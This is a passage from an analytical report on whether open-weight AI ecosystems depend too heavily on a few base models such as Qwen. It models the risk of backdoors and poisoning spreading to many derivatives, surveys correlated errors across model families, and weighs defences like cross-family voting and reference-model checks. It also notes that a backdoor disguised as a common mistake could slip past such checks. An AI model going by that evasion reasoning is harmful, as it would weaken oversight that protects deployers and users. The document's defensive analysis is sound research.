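A ransomware gang may be satisfied with access to any one of several hundred companies. If those companies are spread over all the bases, the gang needs only one base with an implant it can use. With p at 1 percent, its chance of finding one is 1 percent with one base, 4.9 percent with five and 18 percent with twenty. This assumes that the gang can try every base. If it can try only one, more bases don't improve its odds.

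The chance that fine-tuning destroys the implant gives the victims little protection. Suppose twenty of the companies use the compromised base, and each has an independent, even chance of destroying the implant during fine-tuning. The chance that all twenty destroy it is about one in a million. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, argues that diversity in computer systems reduces the risk of one catastrophic failure by adding more places where something can fail.

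A wider spread of bases across companies does little to protect a company that an attacker has singled out, because the attacker will go after whichever base that company uses. The Register (2014) quotes a security specialist who warns that even the least popular platforms are at risk if somebody has a reason to attack them. If the company itself runs several bases with access to the same data, its risk goes up, which is Schneier's weakest-link objection.

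Diversity inside each company can undo the benefit of diversity across companies. If every company ran all five bases, and an implant in any one of them were enough to steal a company's data, every company would be exposed at once in 4.9 percent of years, compared with 1 percent if they all used the same single base. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a related problem in banking, where diversification that makes each bank safer can make many banks more likely to fail together if they all diversify in the same way.

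*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation within a firm from correlation between firms, and notes that insider attacks are strongly correlated within a firm but only weakly between firms. The loss model covers correlation between firms, and assumes that each product uses one base and that different firms choose different bases.

### A publisher who implants its own model

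When the publisher itself is the attacker, pᵢ depends mainly on its intentions, the pressure on it and the risk of getting caught. Developers can limit the damage it could do only by having fewer derivatives descend from its models. At the February shares, Alibaba could in principle reach q × 69 percent of new derivatives, and spreading them across more sizes and generations of Qwen would not change that. For a government that can give orders to several publishers, the relevant figure is their combined share.

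Each additional publisher is also another one that has to be honest. Suppose one publisher has a 2 percent chance of implanting something and four others each have a 0.5 percent chance, independently. If everyone used the same one of the four more trustworthy publishers, the expected share affected with q at 1 would be 0.5 percent, and expected squared harm would be 0.0050. Splitting use evenly across all five raises the expected share to 0.8 percent but lowers expected squared harm to 0.0016. The split therefore raises average harm but greatly reduces catastrophic harm, even though it includes the least trusted publisher.

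It is hard to say how a publisher's share affects its intentions. An implant would be more useful to a dominant publisher because it could reach more systems, but the publisher would also have more business to lose if someone found the implant.

### Moving to a less secure base

Moving a share d of all derivatives from base A to base B changes the expected affected share by q × d × (pB − pA). That share therefore rises whenever B is more likely than A to carry an implant, no matter how concentrated the population was before the move.

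The effect on squared harm is less simple. In the next table, everyone starts on base A, which has a 1 percent chance of carrying an implant. Base B has an independent 3 percent chance, and q is 1.

| Share of derivatives moved to B | Expected share affected | Expected squared harm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.0100 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 0.0076 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.0102 |
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.0300 |

Moving a quarter of the derivatives to B reduces squared harm by 24 percent, but the expected share of derivatives affected rises by half. An even split is worse than the original monoculture on both measures. For two independent bases with small failure probabilities pA and pB, squared harm is lowest when B's share of the derivatives is roughly pA / (pA + pB), so a base three times as risky as the other should have about a quarter of them.

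Adding bases could bring in less secure ones, which would offset some of the benefit. Five equally used, independent bases could each have up to a 4.3 percent chance of carrying an implant before their expected squared harm matched that of a single base with a 1 percent chance. If the correlation between implants in different bases (ρ) is 0.3, that limit falls to 2.2 percent.

The 2021 simulations also show that adding a weaker alternative can increase the damage. When half the computers moved from an operating system with a 20 percent chance of a flaw to one with a 40 percent chance, the share of compromised applications rose from 37 to 45 percent, a relative increase of 22 percent. With an attacker who could exploit every flaw, using ten versions of each program led to 1.5 times as much damage as using a single version that was half as likely to be flawed. Both results are averages, so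 they include the added damage from weaker software but do not capture the benefit of avoiding sudden, large failures.

### When harm grows faster than the share affected

The case for diversity in this model depends heavily on assuming that harm grows with the square of the share affected. If harm grows in proportion to the share, spreading derivatives over equally risky bases leaves expected harm unchanged. If it grows more slowly, spreading increases expected harm. If harm grew with the square root of the share, for instance, expected harm would be 0.0100 for one base and 0.0221 for five. How harm grows with the share affected probably differs from one kind of harm to another.

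Repairs are the clearest case of damage growing faster than the number of failures. In the earlier example of one technician repairing a hundred machines, the total waiting time grew almost exactly with the square of the number of failures. Waiting time could grow in a similar way if companies had to replace a popular base that turned out to carry an implant, though some could hire more help or switch the product off while they waited.

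Harm can also grow faster when the substitutes people rely on fail at the same time. If one bank's AI system fails, customers can often pay with a card from another bank, unless that bank uses the same model and fails too. Similarly, an electricity company can lend repair crews to a neighbor only if it doesn't need them itself. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British financial regulation, argues that no single firm can see a shared dependence on one model or fix it with its own controls. *SoK* (2026) describes the same danger for critical infrastructure, where a compromised AI supply chain could affect otherwise unconnected organizations.

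Insurers can pay claims only up to a limit, so it matters how many firms fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) classifies dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms for $10 million each and has $50 million to pay claims in a year. It can pay five full claims, and the firms must bear any losses beyond that. If the firms were split equally among five bases and one base failed, the insurer could not pay all twenty affected firms in full. With twenty equal bases, a single failure would produce five full claims, which it could pay.

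The harm from theft of personal data is often closer to proportional to the number of people affected. If an implanted model leaks the home addresses of one company's customers, the harm to those customers is about the same whether or not other companies leak theirs. A wider spread of bases would then make the total harm vary less from year to year without lowering its average.

Some harms level off early as an attacker compromises more systems. If ten contractors hold the same design, a spy who steals it from one gains little by robbing the other nine. Any machines beyond the number needed to overwhelm a website with traffic are wasted.

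A secret backdoor may also do less harm than its reach suggests, because using it risks revealing it. An attacker with a backdoor in thousands of products may trigger it in only a few valuable ones to keep it secret for longer. In that case, the damage depends more on which companies use the base than on how many do. The number of companies matters more if the attacker plans a single large attack, such as disabling many systems at the start of a war, and doesn't care whether anyone finds the backdoor afterward.

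## Do different base families fail independently?

Different base families often make the same unintentional errors, so a mix of them gives less protection than their number suggests. They are probably much less likely to share deliberate implants, at least when their publishers are rivals, but nobody has data on this. The difference matters because in the loss model, when the correlation (ρ) between bases was 0.3, almost a third of the expected harm from using a single base remained no matter how many bases developers used.

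### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers relied on independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

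Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the control program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

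Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced shared failures on only about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot to check for 180. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably easier to get wrong.

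Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the technique, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual way of writing software. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They added that a NASA group that included one of the critics had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs.

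Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 0.004 percent, about 17 times less often. Based on the published failure rates, groups of three would have failed on only about 0.0001 percent of inputs if the failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Its 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma, wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

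Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million across all possible groups of three programs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. In almost a third of the groups, at least two members failed on the same input, so a correct third member would have been outvoted.

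### What base families share

Publishers train their base families separately, but on overlapping data. Spiro (2026) suggests in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from much the same web pages, are trained similarly on human ratings, and use the same basic design, the transformer.

Shared web data is probably the easiest way for an outsider to get one implant into several families. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant, at around 250. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would have required about 43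 times as many poisoned documents for the largest dataset as for the smallest.

An attacker who gets a few hundred documents into places that several publishers collect from could therefore reach small and large models in different families at once. But publishers collect pages at different times and filter them differently, and a backdoor also has to survive the later stages of training. The backdoor in the main experiments only made a model produce gibberish, which is simpler than getting it to omit a security check for one company.

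Training more models on the same data does little to reduce faults that come from the data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes these faults from bad luck in the random choices made during training. Retraining with new random numbers may avoid the bad luck, but if the data contains no examples of some rare group, every model trained on it is likely to fail on that group. The theory deals with simple yes-or-no classifiers and missing examples, but the same reasoning should apply to a poisoned page that every publisher has collected.

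Synthetic data can also link families through distillation, as when some versions of Qwen and Llama were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student model could acquire a teacher's traits from data with no visible sign of them, but they did not see this when the student and teacher had different base models. Hidden traits are therefore less likely to spread between families than visible ones.

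Different families also run on the same software. One example is the chat template, a small program that arranges the turns of a conversation into the single piece of text a model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted only 3,130 distinct templates in 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, or about 575 files per template. Tampering with a template can change how a model behaves without altering its weights. Moving from Qwen to Gemma would not protect a company from a fault in software that runs both, although its engineers can inspect and patch that software like any other.

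### How often language models make the same mistakes

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models with shared components fail the same people. If two models each fail 10 percent of people, and their failures are independent, they would be expected to both fail the same 1 percent. If they actually both fail 2 percent, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 2. A ratio above 1 means that the failures coincide more often than chance would predict.

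On credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally had a higher ratio than models trained on different examples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how often models failed together. In the image experiments, models adapted from one base failed together less often than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset, perhaps because the base had learned from far more varied pictures. Adapted models with frozen base weights failed together more often than fully fine-tuned ones. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that customization makes products more diverse, at least in their ordinary errors.

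More recent studies compare whole language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The 71 models on one leaderboard agreed 60 percent of the time on average, whereas picking wrong answers at random from four-choice questions would produce agreement a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

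On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Both effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between actual agreement and chance, so most of that gap must have other causes. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

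One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. One possible explanation is a shared lineage that was not disclosed. If so, a customer who bought both models as a safeguard would have bought two versions of much the same model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy:

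similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, for an expected agreement of 82 percent. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91 percent, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The full version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

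By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures are out of date. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are common to several families.

### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

Besides making accidental errors on tests, models can fail when an attacker deliberately searches for their weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks are needed to break every model in a pool. It divides that number by the number of models to calculate the pool's systemic robustness.

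Suppose a pool has six models, A to F. One attack breaks A, B, C and D, a second breaks D and E, and a third breaks E and F. Breaking all six models takes two attacks, the first and the third, so the pool's systemic robustness is 2/6, or 0.33. In a second pool of six, each model can also be broken, but no attack works on more than one model. Breaking that whole pool takes six attacks, so it scores 1. Testing the models one at a time would make the two pools look equally weak.

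In a large pool, finding the smallest set of attacks takes too long. The researchers instead looked for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. This can use more attacks than necessary, so the true minimums may be lower than the reported numbers.

The table shows the average number of attacks needed to make every language model in a pool comply with a harmful request, before and after all the models were trained on answers from the same teacher.

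| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight models from five publishers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Even before the extra training, an attacker needed fewer attacks than there were models, with 0.68 attacks per model for the pool from five publishers and 0.54 for the mostly Qwen pool. One would expect this difference if models in the same family share more weaknesses, but the pools differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

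Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs cut the number for the more diverse pool by 25 percent. The eight models still came from separate base models, so a count of base families would have stayed the same.

Part of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself, which often weakens a model's refusals. A pool of weaker models takes fewer attacks to break even if the models share no new weaknesses. In a separate pool of ten small language models, however, systemic robustness (measured for breaking 85 percent of the pool) fell by 15 percent, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3 percent. In a test with handwritten-digit classifiers, training on one teacher's labels also made the pool easier to break, although the individual models stayed about as hard to fool as before. A shared teacher therefore probably creates shared weaknesses beyond the general effect of fine-tuning.

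### Agreement compared with what?

Every claim of excess agreement depends on a baseline, which is how much agreement independent models would show. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the usual baseline is too simple because it ignores how hard each question is. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 10 percent chance of missing an easy question and a 70 percent chance of missing a hard one, so each is wrong 40 percent of the time. A baseline that uses only this overall rate predicts that both will be wrong on 16 percent of questions. They will both be wrong on 25 percent, even if their errors are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones.

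When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement on the two leaderboards disappeared. For some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong. If every model shares a blind spot, the method counts the questions they miss as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analyzing OpenAI's models alone, which produced almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

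The objection is strong against claims about why models agree, but it matters less for fault tolerance. In the example, the models are both wrong on 25 percent of questions, whatever the reason, so a system that relies on one to correct the other fails on those questions. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. The reason does matter when deciding what to change. A new base family may help with a blind spot that comes from training data, but it is unlikely to help much with a question that is hard for every model.

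The choice of measure can also exaggerate agreement. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer close to 50 percent would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 includes some of this built-in correlation, so it isn't a good estimate of how much the models have in common.

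### Honest errors and planted ones

None of these studies measured whether implanted backdoors occur in several model families at once. Models tend to make the same ordinary error when a question is hard or when their training data is misleading in the same way. Neither cause would make a model without a backdoor misbehave on another model's trigger, so two models could make nearly identical mistakes on every benchmark even if only one had a backdoor.

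The correlation between implants depends on how they get in. The ratings in the table are judgments because there are no confirmed cases to count.

| How the implant gets in | What would put it in two families | Likely correlation between rival publishers |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher plants it | The two publishers cooperate, or one government orders both to do it | Very low, but higher within one jurisdiction |
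| An intruder or employee plants it | Separate break-ins, or access through a shared supplier | Low |
| Poisoned web pages | Both publishers collect the pages and fail to filter them out | Moderate |
| Answers from a compromised teacher model | Both publishers train on answers that contain the behavior | Moderate |

A company that plants a backdoor in its own model has good reason to hide it from competitors, who could expose it. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, published the report about Qwen's attempted upload. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore probably much too high for backdoors planted by rival publishers. With a ρ of 0.05, five equal bases in the loss model would have an expected squared harm of 0.0025, close to the 0.0021 for fully independent bases. For poisoned web data, a ρ of 0.3 may be reasonable.

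Experiments are unlikely to show whether different base families fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs have to be extremely reliable, no practical amount of testing can establish that separately written versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The same is true of implants, so any estimate of ρ has to rest on reasoning about who could plant one and why.

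### Can one family check another?

If rival publishers' implants are nearly independent, an operator could use a model from one family to detect an implant in another, by having three models vote or by comparing one model's output with a reference model's.

Voting across model families reduces risk much less when their failures are correlated. Suppose three models from different families each have a 1 percent chance of carrying an implant. If the implants are independent, the chance that at least two models are compromised is 0.03 percent. If a common cause gives all three the same outcome 30 percent of the time (ρ = 0.3), the chance is 0.32 percent. Voting then reduces the risk by a factor of about 3 instead of 33, compared with using one model. In either case, two compromised models would win the vote only if the same trigger set off both implants and they produced matching outputs.

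A vote also requires answers that a computer can compare. Ron and colleagues could run their programs and compare the outputs exactly, but three correct essays will all be worded differently, and three correct programs will be written differently. Running the programs doesn't always expose a flaw, because a program that lets a user read another user's files may still give the same results as the others on every normal request.

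Comparing two models is cheaper, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of this kind from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the control system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. An AI agent could similarly hold back an action its models disagreed about until a person approved it.

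A reference model can also check text as the main model generates it. CleanGen, which Li, Xu and colleagues published in 2024, looks for words to which the main model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does, and replaces them with words from the reference model. A backdoor tends to produce such words because it makes the attacker's text unusually probable. In tests on five backdoor attacks, attack success rates were lower with CleanGen than with five other defenses, and it added little to the running time. The reference model can itself contain a backdoor, as long as the same attacker didn't plant it.

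#### False alarms and running cost

Honest models often disagree. On one difficult multiple-choice test that Goel and colleagues used, a Llama model was right 51 percent of the time and a smaller Qwen model 41 percent. The two must have given different answers on at least 10 percent of the questions, so a checker that flagged every disagreement would have raised an alarm on at least that many.

Because triggers are rare, even a far better checker would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, ten of them contain a trigger, and the checker wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms a day to find ten real attacks. If the model tries to send data outside the company in 10,000 of those requests, checking only these would reduce the false alarms to about 100. The checker would still catch attacks that send data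 out, but would miss any that work in another way.

Running three models of the same size takes about three times as much computation as running one, and the system must wait for at least two answers to get a majority. A reference model a tenth of the size adds roughly a tenth to the computation if it processes the same text. A full-sized reference model that checks only 1 percent of requests adds about 1 percent. The checker could also carry an implant, so a checker that can only block actions is safer than a second agent that can take them.

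#### Why shared errors weaken the check

Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal an error that both make, so an attacker can hide a backdoor by making it look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose many models sometimes omit the check that stops one user from reading another's files. A backdoor that makes a model omit that check will not stand out, because a clean reference model may also omit it or approve code without it. A backdoor that sends data to a strange address is much easier to catch, since a clean model would rarely do that.

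Shared mistakes also bias models that grade other models' work. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged the smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and the Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another family helps, unless that judge makes the same mistakes.

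A more capable checker wastes less of the staff's time on false alarms than a weaker one, but it is also likely to share more of its mistakes with the model it checks. For the most dangerous actions, the operator may be able to avoid this tradeoff by using a check that isn't a language model, such as a list of approved network addresses. The list doesn't depend on web data or a teacher model, costs almost nothing to run, and would block an unexpected upload whichever base family the agent came from.

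## What would more diversity cost in capability, and who would pay?

In late November 2026, replacing the best small or mid-sized open-weight model with an even mix of models from the five best publishers would have lowered capability by about 20 points on a leading index. Qwen3.8 27B loses roughly as much when it runs at low instead of maximum reasoning effort. Developers who leave the most popular base model take this loss themselves, though much of the protection against shared failures goes to everyone else.

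### Why developers pick the same base

Performance leads between open models are often small, but Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead can produce a large lead in adoption, because developers choose the best model by default. If a hundred developers each need a model of a certain size and consult the same ranking, they could all choose the top model even if it leads by only one point.

A full range of sizes also attracts developers, who can test an idea on a small model and move to a larger one without changing their tools. Alibaba released 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. In February 2026, six of the small ones had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other publishers together, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so a publisher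 that releases only large models misses most of the demand.

Licenses matter too. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's earlier success partly to its permissive license, though that license still requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that has few conditions and is already familiar to most corporate lawyers.

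A popular base also has better support, which makes it more popular. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives its highest score to Nanbeige4.3-33B, from a small Chinese laboratory, but lists no company that hosts it. Ten companies host Qwen3.8 27B, which scores 3 points lower. Developers who want the top model would have to host it themselves.

### When the best choice for each firm is worse for all

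*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. The paper studied firms that rank job applicants using either their own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that every firm can buy.

This example uses invented numbers. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, two good and one bad. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm's own evaluator ranks the bad candidate first 25 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 50 percent. The algorithm ranks the bad candidate first only 10 percent of the time, second 45 percent and last 45 percent.

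If both firms use their own evaluators, the one that goes first hires a good candidate 75 percent of the time. The other firm then uses a separate list, which may not repeat the first list's mistake, and succeeds 72 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they share a list. The first firm succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the second has to take the next name, which is a good candidate only 55 percent of the time.

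| This firm uses | Chance of a good hire if the competitor uses its own evaluator | Chance of a good hire if the competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Its own evaluator | 73.4% | 70.6% |
| The algorithm | 82.8% | 72.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the competitor does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 72.5 percent chance of a good hire, slightly less than the 73.4 percent if neither had bought it.

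The loss is also small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one, the firms do about 4 percent worse with the algorithm, and in another, with three firms, each gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. In one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that firms acting selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. Their proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Without the second condition, the loss has no limit, and a backdoor that favored certain applicants could violate that condition.

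Choosing a base model is only partly like hiring. Once one firm hires a candidate, the other can't, but any number of developers can download equally good copies of Qwen. The result therefore gives no reason to expect worse products in ordinary times just because many developers share a base. It applies more directly when firms use derivatives of one base to screen job applicants.

The two choices do have a similar conflict of incentives. Moving to a more popular but equally risky base doesn't raise a developer's own risk in the loss model, but it makes a very large failure worse for everyone. A developer has some selfish reasons to avoid popular bases, since attackers prefer large targets and repairs can take a long time after a shared failure. But those benefits are distant and uncertain, whereas a better model helps the product immediately.

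### The capability gap in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, estimates general ability with its Progress Index, which gives a model more credit for passing harder tests. Epoch AI, which publishes a similar index, explains that only the differences between such scores are meaningful. A loss stated in points is therefore more informative than one stated as a percentage.

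The table compares the best open-weight model in each class with the average of the best models from five publishers. The figures for mid-sized models come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. The figures in the last row come from the company's *Comparison of Open Source Models* and use its Intelligence Index, which has a different scale.

| Size and index | Best model | Best Qwen model listed | Average of the five best publishers | Best model from outside China |
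|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4–40 billion parameters, Progress Index | Nanbeige4.3-33B, 306 | 303 | 283 | K2 Horizon MoVA, 281 |
| 40–150 billion parameters, Progress Index | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 284 | 261 | 265 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 284 |
| Any size, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 20 | 35 | Inkling 2 Small, 31 |

For small models, an even spread over five publishers lowers average capability by 23 points compared with the best model and 20 compared with Qwen. An even split between Nanbeige and Qwen would lower it by less than 2 points, and would remove about half of the expected squared harm if the two fail independently. But both publishers are Chinese, so this split would not protect against a legal order that covered both. The best small model from outside China, K2 Horizon MoVA from Abu Dhabi, is 25 points behind the leader, and the best American one, Meta's Muse Glimmer,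 is 39 behind.

Among mid-sized models, developers who now use Qwen would gain from an even spread, because the spread's average score is about 4 points higher than Qwen's. Nvidia leads this class, with InclusionAI 3 points behind. InclusionAI belongs to Ant Group, which Alibaba partly owns, so it may not be fully independent of Alibaba.

The gap is largest at the top, where an even spread would lower the average from 47 to 35. Size explains some of this, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as the next-best model. Among the five models with 550 to 775 billion parameters, the best scores 35 and the average is 32.

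These scores probably overstate the loss for many products. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that most corporate AI work doesn't require the smartest model. A lower-scoring model can also be cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million output tokens in testing, while Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million and scored only 3 points higher on the Intelligence Index.

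The ranking may also differ for a particular developer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and the company measures other languages separately. The company tests models as released, whereas a developer wants to know how good a model will be after fine-tuning.

#### How quickly the gaps change

Gaps of this size can open or close within a year. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Qwen3.5 27B level with Qwen's 122-billion-parameter model, which now has 261 points on the Progress Index. Gemma 4 31B has 254, so Qwen's lead over Google among small models in April was equivalent to about 7 points. By late November the lead was 49 points, because Alibaba had released Qwen3.8 while Google's best small open model was still Gemma 4.

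The lead among mid-sized models moved the other way, from Chinese developers to an American one. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b, then the strongest American open-weight model, behind both DeepSeek R1 and the larger Qwen3 235B (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fifteen months later, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model was 23 points ahead of Qwen's nearest equivalent. Each lead depends largely on who released a model most recently, so a developer who stays with a slightly weaker base may not be behind for long.

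### The price of another base

Published training costs usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek reported that the final run for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at its assumed price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes staff, data and earlier experiments.

Training costs rise with model size. Meta reports using 1.46 million chip-hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 7 million for the 70-billion version and 30.8 million for the 405-billion version. At the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, those runs would have cost about $3 million, $14 million and $62 million.

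Both examples date from 2024, and the leading models have grown since. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The computation needed to train on a given amount of text is roughly proportional to that number, so a run similar to DeepSeek-V3's would cost about $16 million at the larger size, excluding extra text, reinforcement learning and failed attempts.

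Even a very large budget doesn't guarantee a base model that developers want. Reflection, an American startup, raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models. Its Beam 1.0 has 501 billion parameters but scores 18 on the Intelligence Index, 2 points below a Qwen model about a twentieth its size.

A new publisher can save money by training on an existing model's answers. Thinking Machines, for example, pretrained Inkling itself but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This makes the new base less independent, because models trained on one teacher model's answers tend to share weaknesses.

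### Moving a product to another base

A developer can't move its adapter to a new base model, because the adapter's matrices fit only one set of weights, but it can usually reuse its examples to train a new one. For a light adaptation, the computing costs almost nothing. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made the s1 reasoning model by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which comes to $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

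Switching to a new base can be expensive for a developer that has heavily adapted its current one. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base from the Chinese company Z.ai, using 512 H200 chips for two months. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.5 million, and moving to a new base could mean paying most of it again.

For a typical derivative, switching base models probably costs more in staff time than in computing. The developer has to rewrite prompts, repeat its tests and find out which behaviors of the old model its product relied on. If three engineers spent a month on this at $15,000 each, it would cost $45,000, about 3,000 times the cost of computing in the s1 example. The salaries are illustrative, but costs on this scale may explain why a firm with a working product would want a strong reason to switch.

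Spreading new projects over more base models doesn't require anyone to migrate, so a firm that hasn't yet chosen one gives up only the difference in capability.

### Splitting the defenders' effort

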